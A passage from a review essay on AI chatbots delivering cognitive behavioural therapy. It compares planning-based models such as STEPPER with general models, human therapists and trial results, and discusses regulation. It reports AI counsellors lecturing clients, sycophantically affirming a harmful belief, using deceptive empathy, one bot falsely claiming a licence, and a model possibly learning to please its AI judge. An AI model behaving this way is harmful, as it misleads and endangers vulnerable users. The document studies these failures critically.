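Lee and colleagues also labelled each question and reflection by type. About 76% of GPT-4o's questions asked the client to identify a concrete problem or step, and only 8% asked for evidence for or against a thought. The final STEPPER asked about evidence more often than anything else (24% of its questions). An emotion was named in 58% of GPT-4o's reflections and 36% of STEPPER's. So GPT-4o did ask questions, but mostly to collect information about the problem, and it seldom asked the client to examine a thought.

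GPT-4o's prompt gave it little reason to do more. The prompt set out the role and told the model to greet the client and finish by the last turn, but it didn't ask for a plan. GPT-4o could presumably have made one, since the smaller GPT-4o mini did most of the writing for STEPPER's planned training conversations. Both general-purpose models were also well behind the best models of 2026. The scores come from a 2024 model with a short prompt, and a current model with a good planning prompt might do much better.

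### What the simulated clients reported

GPT-4o, still in the role of the client, also rated each session from 1 to 5 on 14 items from the Session Reactions Scale-3.

| Client's reaction (1–5) | GPT-4o | STEPPER, no planning | STEPPER, planning | Final STEPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful reactions, average | 3.29 | 3.19 | 3.66 | 3.68 |
| Feeling supported | 4.72 | 4.49 | 4.76 | 4.78 |
| New insight | 2.98 | 3.25 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
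| Emotional relief | 3.00 | 2.88 | 3.23 | 3.30 |
| Hindering reactions, average | 1.86 | 1.91 | 1.72 | 1.66 |
| Feeling stuck | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.96 | 1.91 |
| Lack of guidance | 1.80 | 2.02 | 1.64 | 1.58 |
| Discomfort with the counsellor's suggestions | 1.48 | 1.63 | 1.79 | 1.71 |

Clients felt about equally supported by GPT-4o and the final STEPPER, but they gained more insight from STEPPER and felt less stuck. Still, they hardly complained about a lack of guidance from GPT-4o, giving it an average score of 1.80 on that measure, where 1 is the best possible score.

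The general-purpose models did better on one measure, clients' discomfort about doing what the counsellor suggested. Discomfort was lower with GPT-4o (1.48) and slightly lower with Gemini (1.67) than with the final STEPPER (1.71). STEPPER's higher score may be a normal effect of guidance, because a counsellor who suggests very little gives the client little to be uncomfortable about.

STEPPER's lead over GPT-4o on helpful reactions was largest with clients in the "resistant" group (3.48 against 3.02) and smallest with those who were open to counselling (3.93 against 3.60). This is encouraging evidence that a planned approach can work with less cooperative clients, although the resistant group was fairly mild. It included over-compliant clients and overwhelmed ones, who have trouble staying on topic. Nobody has reported how STEPPER does with the much more difficult clients that Yang and colleagues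 designed.

### With the plan and without it

The cleanest test compares STEPPER with and without planning, before preference training. Both versions used the same underlying model and counselled the same clients, and GPT-4o scored them both. Planning raised the strategy score from 3.15 to 4.69 and the guided discovery score from 4.14 to 5.00.

The gain in warmth was much smaller, from 5.64 to 5.81 out of 6, but there was little room for improvement. More importantly, warmth didn't fall. Clients of the planning version also felt more supported (4.76 against 4.49), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a structured counsellor has to be cold. Perhaps clients feel more supported when the counsellor uses what they have said.

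Lee and colleagues illustrate the difference with clients upset about the cost of a holiday. One says that the trip was nice "but the money part ruined everything". The version without planning answers that this sounds incredibly overwhelming and that anyone would feel anxious. The final STEPPER tells a similar client, "Let's slow this down and focus on one piece first", and picks the thought about the budget. (That reply contains no validation at all, so it may have been the better therapeutic move and still have felt a bit brisk.)

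The two versions were almost equally varied in their questions and reflections, with entropy scores of 1.93 without planning and 2.06 with it. GPT-4o scored 1.07. The version without planning therefore used many different techniques but still had a weak strategy. This comparison supports Lee and colleagues' conclusion that variety isn't enough without guidance on when and how to use each technique.

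Llama-Psych8k used the same underlying Llama model as STEPPER but no plans, and it scored 4.59 for strategy, only 0.10 below STEPPER with planning. It was much worse at covering the client's automatic thoughts (3.77 against 5.36 on an extra item that Lee and colleagues added). Still, a written plan is only one way to score well on strategy, and learning from records of real counselling may be another.

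It also makes the unplanned STEPPER seem a rather weak baseline. That version was trained on conversations in which a plan determined every step, but it had no plan to follow itself, so it may have learned some techniques without the reasons for using them. A model trained on good conversations without plans would be a stronger baseline, and Llama-Psych8k is roughly that.

Preference training made little difference to these results. It raised the strategy score by 0.06 and lowered guided discovery by the same amount. Hindering reactions fell from 1.72 to 1.66. Lee and colleagues suggest that the version without preference training scored higher for guidance because its style was more direct, with frequent questions. STEPPER had almost all of its advantage over the version without planning before preference training began.

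### One model in every role

GPT-4o filtered STEPPER's training conversations and acted as both client and judge in its preference training. It took both roles again in the final test, so STEPPER's scores may partly reflect its training on GPT-4o's judgments.

GPT-4o gave its own counselling 2.58 for strategy, so it didn't simply favour its own work. The more serious risk is that STEPPER learned what GPT-4o rates highly in a CBT session, some of which may be unrelated to helping clients.

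To check this, Lee and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash play the clients and judge the sessions. Gemini also preferred the final STEPPER to GPT-4o, Llama-Psych8k and CAMEL, so the result doesn't depend on using GPT-4o as the judge. But language models may share biases. If they tend to overrate visible structure, as the LLM judges did in the study of simulated counselling in Japanese, either judge would favour STEPPER.

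The client profiles give STEPPER another advantage, which would remain even with a different judge. They contain exactly what its diagnostic stage is meant to identify. A real client may have no clear automatic thought, or several, or may be upset mainly about a practical problem such as paying the rent.

Human therapists' scores from the same kind of judge help put these numbers in context. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of LLMs in Delivering Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, Bedi, Bucur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o score 17 role-played CBT sessions that licensed professionals had posted on YouTube, with actors playing the clients. Like Lee and colleagues, they took their scoring method from the CACTUS project.

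| Skill (0–6) | Human therapists | Final STEPPER |
|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal effectiveness | 4.35 | 5.85 |
| Understanding | 3.88 | 4.77 |
| Guided discovery | 3.41 | 4.94 |
| Focus | 3.53 | 5.11 |
| Strategy | 3.29 | 4.75 |

A small model from 2024 with some extra training scored far higher at CBT than licensed therapists demonstrating it to the public, probably because GPT-4o gives higher marks to tidy written sessions with cooperative simulated clients than to transcripts of people talking. Comparisons between models tested with the same clients are still useful, but a score of 4.75 doesn't mean that STEPPER would pass a therapist's exam.

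Bedi and colleagues also had five models write the therapist's next lines in these sessions, with and without passages from CBT tutorials. Strategy scores ranged from 1.76 to 2.71, and the passages didn't raise any model's score. General advice about CBT may be a poor substitute for a plan made for one client. However, the models were given the whole session when they had no passages but only its last three turns when they did, so the missing context could have cancelled out any benefit.

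### Do experts value guidance more than empathy?

Three mental health professionals compared the final STEPPER with GPT-4o, Llama-Psych8k and CAMEL on 150 dialogues, choosing the better counsellor on each criterion and overall. They preferred STEPPER, especially for how it explored clients' thoughts and chose strategies. This is better evidence than a language model's scores. But the same three people also rated STEPPER's training data and gave it nearly full marks, so they may have just liked its style of CBT. The clients in the dialogues were also simulated.

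One of the three, a clinical psychologist with a doctorate, thought the training conversations were particularly suitable for intake sessions, initial check-ins and other brief or early work, which is a more modest use than readers might expect from the test scores.

Lee and colleagues also found that the experts' overall preference was more closely related to guiding, strategy and specificity than to interpersonal effectiveness. They conclude from this that precise guidance plays a "more therapeutically meaningful role than emotional empathy alone".

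I don't think the correlations support that conclusion, because the counsellors were all about equally warm. GPT-4o scored the four models between 5.63 and 5.85 for interpersonal effectiveness. If the experts saw similarly small differences, warmth could hardly have affected their choices, however much they cared about it. Suppose you are choosing between four kind therapists, and one has a much better idea of what to do about your panic attacks. You'll choose that one, and kindness will look irrelevant, even though you might have chosen differently if that therapist were rude.

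The experts' preferences also can't show which clients would have felt better a month later. The experts compared sessions on the criteria of a CBT scale, most of which concern structure and technique, and we would expect people trained in CBT to value those.

Separating the effect of guidance from that of empathy requires a comparison model that is at least as warm as STEPPER but doesn't guide. SmileChat, the empathy-focused model, doesn't meet this requirement because it scored only 4.18 for interpersonal effectiveness. It is a Chinese model, and the team ran all its conversations through the translation service DeepL in both directions. One of its replies to an overwhelmed client begins, "Darling, everything, big or small, has its meaning." "Darling" is probably an overly literal translation of a friendly Chinese form of address, and it would make many English-speaking clients uncomfortable.

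CBT-LLM, the other Chinese model, went through the same translation and did about as badly on interpersonal effectiveness (4.13), although its developers built it for CBT. Clients reported more discomfort with these two than with any other model. Translation probably contributed a lot to SmileChat's poor results, so they are weak evidence of how training for empathy affects a counsellor. The experts didn't compare STEPPER with SmileChat.

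### Sixty-five students and a steered chatbot

Real clients are less predictable than simulated ones. Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, gave 65 young adults with mild to moderate distress one session of CBT with a chatbot. The participants were university students with problems such as presentation anxiety, worrying and perfectionism (Dolan, 2026, *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*). Each session lasted 30 minutes and averaged 49 messages.

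A second model monitored the conversation and the time. It instructed the chatbot when to move from making a connection to working out the problem, then to an intervention, and finally to wrapping up. These instructions guided the chatbot only from phase to phase, which is much coarser than STEPPER's list of actions. Within an intervention, the chatbot had to generate the individual steps as it went along.

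Trained graduate students scored the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale. The chatbot averaged 38.1 out of 66 after statistical adjustment, compared with 40.3 for human therapists in earlier studies. It reached 40, the usual pass mark, in 30 of the 65 sessions.

The chatbot did better than the human therapists on general skills such as empathy, validation and collaboration, but worse on CBT techniques. Dolan reports that it had trouble identifying the students' key beliefs, leading them to their own discoveries and adapting its strategy to each person. This fits the complaint that models validate better than they guide, even though this system was designed to guide. Reaching the intervention phase on time evidently isn't enough if the model can't then fit the technique to the person.

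The comparison with human therapists is less certain than the averages suggest, because the chatbot could have come out level or ahead against a different set of human studies. Herbener and colleagues found that the chatbot was 0.30 standard deviations behind across all 17 comparisons. It was only 0.08 behind in the six high-quality studies, a difference that could easily be chance, and 0.52 ahead in the five medium-quality ones, so the overall gap must come mainly from the remaining six.

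The raters also knew they were scoring a machine, and they worked only from text, whereas the scale's designers expected raters to hear or see the session. No student talked to an unsteered version of the same model, so we can't tell whether the steering improved the sessions or just made them more orderly. The researchers measured skill and not recovery, and Herbener warned in an interview with Dolan that the two aren't the same.

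An earlier comparison favoured human therapists more clearly. *Human Therapists Surpass ChatGPT in Delivering Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* (American Psychiatric Association, 2025) describes a survey, presented at the association's 2025 meeting, in which 75 professionals and trainees read two CBT transcripts and rated the human therapist higher than ChatGPT. However, the survey used only one transcript from each, so the result could be due to one good session or one bad one.

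### The same model with and without clinical reasoning

Limbic, a mental health software company, has run a comparison similar to STEPPER's with live participants. *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Medicine*) describes a "clinical reasoning" system that works on top of an ordinary language model.

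In a randomised, double-blind trial, 227 people had an unscripted therapy session with one of three kinds of counsellor: a plain language model (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3), the same model with Limbic's layer added, or a licensed CBT therapist. Twenty-two clinicians then scored the transcripts on the CTRS without knowing which kind of counsellor each transcript came from.

Models with the layer scored 43% higher on average than models without it, and clinicians preferred them 83% of the time. The improvement was similar for all four models. Human experts did the scoring, and the people in the sessions were real, so the result can't be an artifact of simulated clients.

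The layer also raised the AI agents' scores above those of the human therapists on every skill the clinicians assessed, including empathy and session structure. But users' ratings of the AI agents and the human therapists did not differ significantly. Users may not notice good technique, or a single session may be too short for it to matter to them.

The layer improved empathy and avoidance of harm as well as guided discovery. It changed much more than whether the model followed a plan, so guidance can't be credited with all of the improvement. The trial supports the idea that extra clinical reasoning makes a model behave more like a skilled CBT therapist, but it didn't test whether clients got better.

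Rollwage and colleagues analysed 19,674 conversations with 8,920 users of Limbic's app. Some were members of the public in North America, and others were patients in the English health service's talking therapies programme, who used the app alongside a human therapist. Over about ten weeks, 52% of the users with the most exposure to the clinical reasoning layer recovered, compared with 33% of those with less exposure.

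The difference is large, but nobody assigned these users to more or less exposure. The layer is most active in structured sessions and does little in casual conversation, so the users with high exposure were largely those who did structured sessions. They may have been more motivated, or well enough to concentrate on an exercise, and either would make recovery more likely whatever the layer did.

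An earlier trial from the same company is a good reason to take this possibility seriously. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled conversational agent increases engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy*, compared Limbic's app with digital workbooks of CBT material. They report that the app was 2.4 times more engaging but only "as safe and effective" as the workbooks over six weeks.

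The newsletter Therapist Brief notes that the clinical reasoning study's lead affiliations are with Limbic, which built the system. Blind scoring protects the trial from some kinds of bias, but the company also chose what to build, what to compare it with and which results to put on its website. A replication by a team with no stake in the product would therefore be very valuable.

### Chatbots against a waiting list

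Therabot, from Dartmouth College, has some of the best-known results for symptoms. The team that built it, led by Nicholas Jacobson and Michael Heinz, also ran its trial, and *NEJM AI* published the results in 2025. According to the Geisel School of Medicine's *Dr. Nicholas Jacobson leads Dartmouth research team to develop Therabot* (2025), it was the first generative AI therapy chatbot tested in a randomised trial.

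National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* describes the trial, in which 106 people got Therabot and 104 went on a waiting list. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reports that Therabot did better than the waiting list on depression, anxiety and disordered eating.

Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that Therabot users' symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns related to eating disorders. These figures only compare users with their own earlier scores, so they don't isolate the chatbot's effect, although people often quote them as if they did. Some people on a waiting list also get better, and their improvement has to be subtracted to estimate that effect.

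A trial like this can show that the chatbot as a whole helps, but not which parts of it help. Therabot learned from conversations that its makers based on CBT and other established practice, so its guidance may explain the benefit. But people could also talk to it at any hour, either by starting a conversation or by answering its prompts about how they were feeling, and that may have helped too. Heinz and colleagues write of combining "evidence-based techniques and important nonspecific factors", meaning things like warmth that most therapies share. A kind chatbot with no techniques might also have beaten the waiting list, just as supportive therapy from humans beats control groups.

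*Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* describes a smaller trial by Yokotani and colleagues, in which a chatbot following a structured CBT-style programme reduced university students' anxiety more than a waiting list did. The benefit was still there four weeks later. Students who used the chatbot also expressed sadness and other negative emotions more often, which may be part of how it worked. If so, some of the benefit of a guided programme could come from the chance to express feelings, which a good listener also provides.

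*Breaking Barriers* found a similar pattern in its own test of a CBT chatbot alongside group counselling. Students who had the chatbot improved more on anxiety. The chatbot was built for exercises, but they commonly used it to vent frustration or sadness.

The wider evidence is limited. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, a meta-analysis, found that rule-based chatbots, which follow fixed scripts, have a modest effect on depression. For chatbots that use large language models, it concluded that robust evidence was still lacking because the studies were small. Poorly chosen control groups make the problem worse. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, the protocol for a review of such trials, gives the example of comparing a highly engaging chatbot with minimal educational material. The chatbot's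 users may then do better just because they found it engaging and expected it to help.

### A structured chatbot against ChatGPT

A fairer test compares two chatbots. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) did this with 147 English-speaking adults, none of them in psychiatric treatment. One group of 44 used ChatMind, a solution-focused therapy app. In each session, it identified the person's problem and what they hoped for, then guided them towards a solution or a small step they could take. Another 60 people talked to ordinary ChatGPT, mostly GPT-4o, about whatever was bothering them. The remaining 43 got no treatment.

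Both chatbot groups were supposed to have nine sessions in three weeks. The table gives the differences in improvement between groups, in standard deviations. A positive number means the group named first improved more, and the brackets show the plausible range.

| Measure | ChatMind against no treatment | ChatGPT against no treatment | ChatMind against ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressive symptoms | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.03 (−0.39 to 0.46) |
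| Severity and impairment from depression | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.13 (−0.25 to 0.51) |
| Anxiety | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.11 (−0.32 to 0.54) |
| Well-being | 0.12 | 0.20 | −0.07 (−0.44 to 0.29) |

Both chatbots reduced depressive symptoms more than no treatment did, and the structured one, ChatMind, had almost no advantage over ChatGPT. On a scale from 0 to 27, ChatMind users' scores fell by 2.7 points more than the untreated group's, and ChatGPT users' by 2.5. Both figures are below the 3.3 points or so that researchers usually consider the smallest change that matters to patients. None of the other differences was statistically significant.

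This result counts against the view that structure is what clients are missing, but the plausible ranges are wide enough to include a moderate advantage for either chatbot. Kuta and colleagues planned the trial to detect only a very large effect. In human therapy for depression, supportive treatment does worse than other therapies by about 0.21 standard deviations, and by the usual calculation, detecting a difference that small would take around 350 people in each group. Three weeks is also short if the benefit of guidance comes from skills that improve with practice.

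ChatGPT isn't a purely validating counsellor either. In other studies, GPT-4-era models gave a lot of advice, and some participants in this trial probably got plenty of it. So the trial compared structured help with unstructured help, rather than guidance with validation. *LLM-based chatbots for academic stress counseling* doesn't compare guidance with validation either, because its Socratic and didactic chatbots both guide.

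Neither the trials with waiting-list controls nor Kuta and colleagues' trial gave anyone a chatbot that only reflected and validated. A better test would use the same model and app for everyone. Half the participants would get a version that follows a therapeutic plan, and the other half would get a version told to listen, reflect and validate as well as it can without proposing anything. The researchers would need to measure symptoms several months later.

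Such a trial would also have to record whether people kept using each version. In Kuta and colleagues' trial, 39% of the ChatMind group completed all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. ChatMind users needed a promotional code to start, which may have put some off, and the researchers think the fixed, solution-focused format may also have been less engaging. Among people who completed their sessions, ChatGPT users improved very slightly more on depression. The dropout figures are confusing because, according to the text, 28 of the 44 ChatMind users filled in the final survey, while a table counts only 15 as not having dropped out.

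ChatMind's participants were also likely to be receptive to it, though this didn't seem to help. Many probably came from VOS, a well-being app with the same parent company, because the team recruited through the app's notifications as well as through advertisements and emails. These people already liked using an app for their mental health, and participants on average viewed AI very favourably. If a structured chatbot can't keep most of such a group for three weeks, developers will have to make the structure less burdensome before it can help clients much.

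## When does guidance go wrong, and when is validation the better reply?

A counsellor can carry out every step of a plan and still fail the client, for instance by correcting her thinking before finding out what upset her. Psychologists who read sessions led by a model prompted to use CBT often saw this. Research on human sessions also suggests that reflection should come early, and in some situations a plan should be delayed or dropped.

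### A model that lectured its clients

*Therapy as an NLP Task* (Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues, 2024) compared a model with human counsellors from a text-based support website. The counsellors were peers with 25 to 40 hours of training in CBT techniques, not licensed therapists. Seven of them spent more than a year writing a prompt to make OpenAI's GPT models follow the same method. They tested it in 109 sessions about problems from their own lives and revised it after weekly discussions.

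The researchers then took 27 real sessions that clients had agreed to make public and recreated each one with the model as counsellor. When the model asked how a thought made the client feel, for example, they pasted in what the client had told the human counsellor. Three licensed clinical psychologists scored both versions on the CTRS without being told which counsellor was human.

| Skill (0–6) | Human peers | Model |
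|---|---|---|
| Setting an agenda | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Pacing | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| Focusing on key thoughts and behaviour | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Understanding | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| Applying CBT techniques | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Collaboration | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Guided discovery | 3.9 | 2.5 |

The model set a clearer agenda than the peers but did worse on everything else in the table, most of all on guided discovery. Iftikhar and colleagues say it followed CBT procedure more closely. The psychologists praised its organised sessions but thought the peers applied the techniques better.

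The psychologists mainly complained that the model explained CBT at length and then told clients what to think. One said that collaboration disappears when one person "has the mic for so much of the time". Another remembered a supervisor who told trainees to follow the manual exactly at first and become more flexible later, but the model never became more flexible.

The model also missed cultural cues. One client had panic attacks, and the human counsellor asked whether they were new and learned that he had recently become a father and felt pressure from his culture's expectations of fathers. The model's version of the client mentioned the panic attacks and a child, but the model didn't ask whether he had recently become a father.

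The method did not require the model to lecture, but it did put the model at a disadvantage in some ways. The clients had written their messages to somebody else, so they could not tell the model that it had misunderstood or should slow down. The prompt told it to work through thoughts, feelings and behaviours before challenging a thought, so some of the rigidity came from its instructions. Clients also gave permission to publish after their sessions had ended, and those who disliked their sessions may have refused, which would leave the better human sessions in the comparison.

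These scores are also a reason to be cautious about LLM judges. GPT-4o scored STEPPER much higher than human therapists for guided discovery, but the psychologists ranked a different model well below people with far less training than those therapists. STEPPER may be better than this older, prompted model, but no licensed psychologist has compared it with a human in a blind evaluation.

### Which ethical violations come from guidance?

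The group's next study, *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), looked for breaches of professional ethics in 137 sessions. It adds less new evidence than 137 new sessions would, because the 27 that the psychologists reviewed come from the first study's dataset. The other 110 are peers' trials of their prompts over the same period, this time including some with Llama and Claude models.

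Iftikhar and colleagues sorted what the peers and psychologists reported into 15 violations, two of which concern one-sided direction. In "conversational imbalance", the model writes long, authoritative replies that leave the client little room. In "lacks guided self-discovery", it supplies a solution before the client has had a chance to think of one. This is an ethical problem because clients lose their say in their own treatment, and they may not notice because the advice sounds expert.

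Two more failures involve treating every client the same way. A model showing "rigid methodological adherence" applies the same technique to everyone, and one that "dismisses lived experience" ignores what makes a client different. One client from the Global South said that their mother had found out they had broken some rules, and that it was sad to see her so hurt. The model replied that the client's worth didn't depend on what anyone else did or said. Professional codes require therapists to fit treatment to a client's circumstances, but this reply didn't address the client's worry about their mother.

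"Deceptive empathy" covers phrases such as "I hear you" and "I understand". The psychologists objected that a model has no self to hear or understand, so these words mislead people about what they are talking to. "Pseudo-therapeutic alliance" is the longer-term version, in which the client comes to see the model as a friend and depends on it.

This criticism applies to validating models at least as much as to guiding ones. A model can partly avoid it by saying "It makes sense that you're sad", which is about the client, rather than "I feel your pain", which makes a claim about the model. However, one peer counsellor felt that even "makes sense" was wrong coming from an AI.

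The "gaslighting" category is less convincing. In one example, a peer complained that the model said their own actions contributed to their mental health problems. CBT therapists say this too, when they explain how avoiding something keeps a fear going. Saying so can be cruel or useful, depending on the wording and whether it's true.

The models lectured clients, but they also validated them too readily. One client believed her father wished she had never been born. The model said she had shared a significant pain and called it a heavy burden to bear. All three psychologists thought this made things worse by supporting the belief. The model needed to ask her why she believed it, so less guidance wouldn't have fixed the problem.

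The study doesn't report how often each violation occurred, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier. Developers can use it as a good list of failures to check for, but not to estimate how common those failures are in current systems.

### Good human sessions reflect early

Chiu and colleagues also used BOLT, their framework for labelling what therapists do, to compare human motivational interviewing sessions that experts had labelled as high or low quality, 259 in all.

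| Therapist behaviour | Frequency in good sessions, compared with poor ones |
|---|---|
| Reflecting emotions | 8.3 points higher |
| Asking about experiences | 9.9 points higher |
| Problem-solving | 9.2 points lower |
| Teaching or explaining | 4.6 points lower |

Therapists in good sessions also began reflecting emotions 5.3 turns earlier and needs 8.8 turns earlier. They were 15.9 percentage points more likely to reflect a negative emotion when a client shared one, and 15.0 points less likely to follow a client's insight with an explanation. That restraint makes sense, because a client who has just worked something out doesn't need the therapist to explain it.

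These results support early reflection, but they don't show that it helped clients improve. Chiu and colleagues had no data on outcomes, and the experts presumably judged quality by the standards of motivational interviewing, which value reflection, so the finding may partly reflect how quality was defined. In their meta-analysis, Elliott and colleagues found almost no relationship between how often therapists reflected and whether clients improved.

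The results also don't contradict the case for structure in CBT, because good practice means different things in motivational interviewing and CBT. A man who says "My wife wants me to stop drinking, and maybe she's right" is still undecided. If the counsellor offers him a plan, he may start defending his drinking, so offering one at that point is a mistake in motivational interviewing. But when a woman comes to CBT because she wants to speak in meetings, she has already decided to change, and a CTRS rater will mark the session down if her therapist doesn't help her plan what to say in Thursday's meeting.

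The methods are also more similar than their rating scales make them appear. Problem-solving in BOLT means offering solutions, which a CBT therapist using guided discovery also tries to avoid. A CBT session can open with several turns of reflection and still follow a plan.

### When should a plan wait?

STEPPER's choice between repeating a step and advancing isn't enough in a crisis. Suppose the designer from the earlier example is asked to rate her failure from 0 to 100 and says, "A hundred. I can't see a reason to carry on." Her answer supplies the rating, so a fixed sequence would move on to comparing other design failures.

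An alarm triggered by certain words isn't a good solution. In the recreated sessions, the model stopped helping when clients used words such as "depression". It told one lonely client that it couldn't provide the help they needed and that they should talk to a professional or someone they trusted. The psychologists agreed that the model shouldn't try to treat this client, but one called the reply abandonment because the client was already upset about rejection. Yet when another client said "I'm worthless" and "I have nothing other than drugs", neither the model nor the human counsellor picked up the signs of depression.

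Under a sound rule, the model would check the meaning of every message for danger, whatever step the plan had reached. If it found danger, it would leave the plan, respond warmly to the distress, explain its limits and give the number of a crisis line (988 in the United States). One of the psychologists said that, ideally, the client would go straight to a person with more training. That person should also decide whether the plan resumes.

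Soon after a death, there may be nothing for a plan to correct. One client in the 2025 study was an only child who had looked after their mother. After she died, they didn't know what they wanted to do, and they kept busy at work to avoid their feelings. Feeling lost after the death of someone you cared for isn't a thinking error, but a model following a fixed sequence could easily classify the work as avoidance and begin an exercise. "You looked after her on your own, and now that's over" would be a better reply than an exercise, and better than the model's actual reply, which included "Oh, dear friend. I see you."

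The planner would therefore need to be able to choose no plan. Before picking a technique, it should check whether the client has had a recent loss and whether the client's thought is mistaken. Because people grieve at different speeds, it would make more sense to start guidance when the client asks for help with something or expresses needless guilt, such as "She'd be alive if I'd visited that day," than after a set number of weeks. Even then, the counsellor should ask permission before examining that thought.

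Resistance is difficult to handle because a client may be refusing the exercise or stating the belief it is meant to examine. The designer might say "This scale is silly", which is a refusal, or "No, the café proved I'm a fraud", which is the belief itself. STEPPER's rule would probably keep it on the same action in both cases. That may be right when she states the belief, but when she refuses the exercise, it means pressing her to do something she has turned down. Simulated clients already showed slightly more discomfort with STEPPER's suggestions than with GPT-4o's, and real clients can leave counselling if they are uncomfortable.

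The rule should distinguish between the two objections. If she refuses the exercise a second time, the model could reflect what she dislikes about it, ask what would be more useful, and offer options, including doing nothing. But it shouldn't drop the subject every time she says no, or it would never examine the beliefs she holds most firmly.

Some clients come to a session without wanting to change anything. A man whose father is in hospital may want ten minutes of company before he goes back to the ward, but following a fixed sequence would mean identifying his automatic thoughts. One peer counsellor complained that the model "consistently wants to offer advice when advice wasn't even needed".

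*How to Counsel Patients About Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a clinical guide, recommends that clinicians start by asking what need the patient wants a chatbot to meet. A model could ask its client a similar question, such as "Do you want to work on this, or would it help more just to talk?" It would have to remember and respect the answer, and it should ask again another day because the answer may change. If the client returns every night with the same argument, listening may have turned into co-rumination, and the model should gently point this out.

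A wrong guess about the automatic thought undermines every later step. Models in the 2025 study repeatedly described quite different thoughts as black-and-white thinking. If a planner had guessed wrong about the client with the hurt mother, all its actions would have concerned self-worth, and a polite client could have completed every one and still been just as worried about their mother.

To catch a wrong guess about the client's problem, the model should state the guess and ask the client to correct it before making a plan. The model can't hear a sigh in a text chat, so it should treat "I guess" or "sort of" as doubt and ask again. It also needs a way to return to the diagnostic stage and a rule for when to do so. For example, it should return if the client believes the thought less but feels just as bad, because the thought probably wasn't the main problem.

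All these rules need testing. Researchers could simulate clients who reveal a death or refuse an exercise halfway through a session, then count how often a model fails to pause its plan when it should and how often it pauses needlessly. Needless pauses matter because a model that drops its plan whenever a client sounds sad will end up only validating.

### Should an unlicensed system direct treatment at all?

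Better rules for pausing won't satisfy someone who thinks a chat model shouldn't direct treatment at all. This objection is mostly about responsibility. Iftikhar and colleagues point out that a therapist in the United States must hold a licence valid where the client is. A professional board can revoke that licence, and the therapist is liable for malpractice, but no board oversees a model in this way. Their example is a "Therapist" character on the website Character.AI that claims to be a licensed counsellor and had taken part in more than 40 million conversations.

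Cooper, Ardlan and Gavazzi (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy*, a work group report for a division of the American Psychological Association, make a related point. A model can have every word a patient has said and still have "nothing at stake in what happens next". Their principles include human accountability and the rule that AI should add to human work without replacing it. (The report is guidance from the group and not the association's policy.)

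Some lawmakers agree. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice* (Ibarra, 2026) reports that a California bill's author wanted to let AI support clinicians and handle administration but not practise psychotherapy. The governor vetoed the bill, according to *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026).

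The usual reply is that a model that only agrees with the client also influences them. The woman who thought her father wished she had never been born got no advice, and the psychologists still thought the conversation had harmed her case. GMJ News' *AI Chatbots Show Persistent Safety Risks in Mental Health Support, Study Finds* (2026) reports similar harm in an evaluation of 810 conversations, though this may be the same audit that Becker's Behavioral Health covered.

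This argument shows that passivity isn't automatically safe, but it doesn't show that guidance from a model is safer, since a bad exercise can do harm that a bland response wouldn't. The argument does weaken the case for banning only guidance. If a law covers only products sold as therapy, people can still talk every night to a general chatbot that may comfort them and agree with them without ever helping them test a belief.

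Skill also doesn't depend on a licence. The peer counsellors in the 2024 study had no licences, yet the psychologists rated them well above the model. The counsellors also made serious mistakes, such as treating self-harm as a normal response to stress. A licence makes someone accountable for such mistakes. A company could take on some of that responsibility through certification, regular audits and professional supervision, all of which Iftikhar and colleagues propose.

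How much direction is sensible probably depends on the risk. A question like "What makes you think he wished that?" is a small intervention that the client can ignore. Telling someone with OCD to leave home without checking the stove is a treatment, and somebody who knows the case should follow up. The objection to direction from an unlicensed source is much stronger for the stove exercise than for the question.

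### What professional bodies advise

The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) tells people not to rely on chatbots or wellness apps for psychotherapy, though they may be useful alongside professional treatment. It contrasts chatbots designed to agree with users with therapists, who learn when to support a patient and when to challenge them. It warns that agreement can reinforce distorted thinking and that chatbots handle crises unpredictably. It also asks lawmakers to stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals.

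The advisory does allow some guided practice. A socially anxious patient might rehearse introductions with a chatbot, provided they then practise with people. The models in *Move by Move* almost never started this kind of rehearsal by themselves.

To discourage dependence, the advisory suggests limiting a chatbot's memory so that users don't imagine a continuing relationship. But memory seemed to be one of the most useful parts of TheraMind, and a course of therapy is hard to run without it. A developer might compromise by having the chatbot remember the plan and the homework but leave out the friendly personal touches, although clients may find that cold.

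Many practitioners surveyed want more oversight. In an American Psychiatric Association (2026) survey of its members about AI, 86% of more than 2,000 respondents supported evidence-based standards for mental health apps. *Psychologists warn of risks as AI use for mental health rises 49%* (Newton, 2026) reports a British Psychological Society poll in which 88% of 197 practitioners were concerned about the lack of clinical oversight. Both surveys measured professionals' opinions, so they can't show how often chatbots help or harm people.

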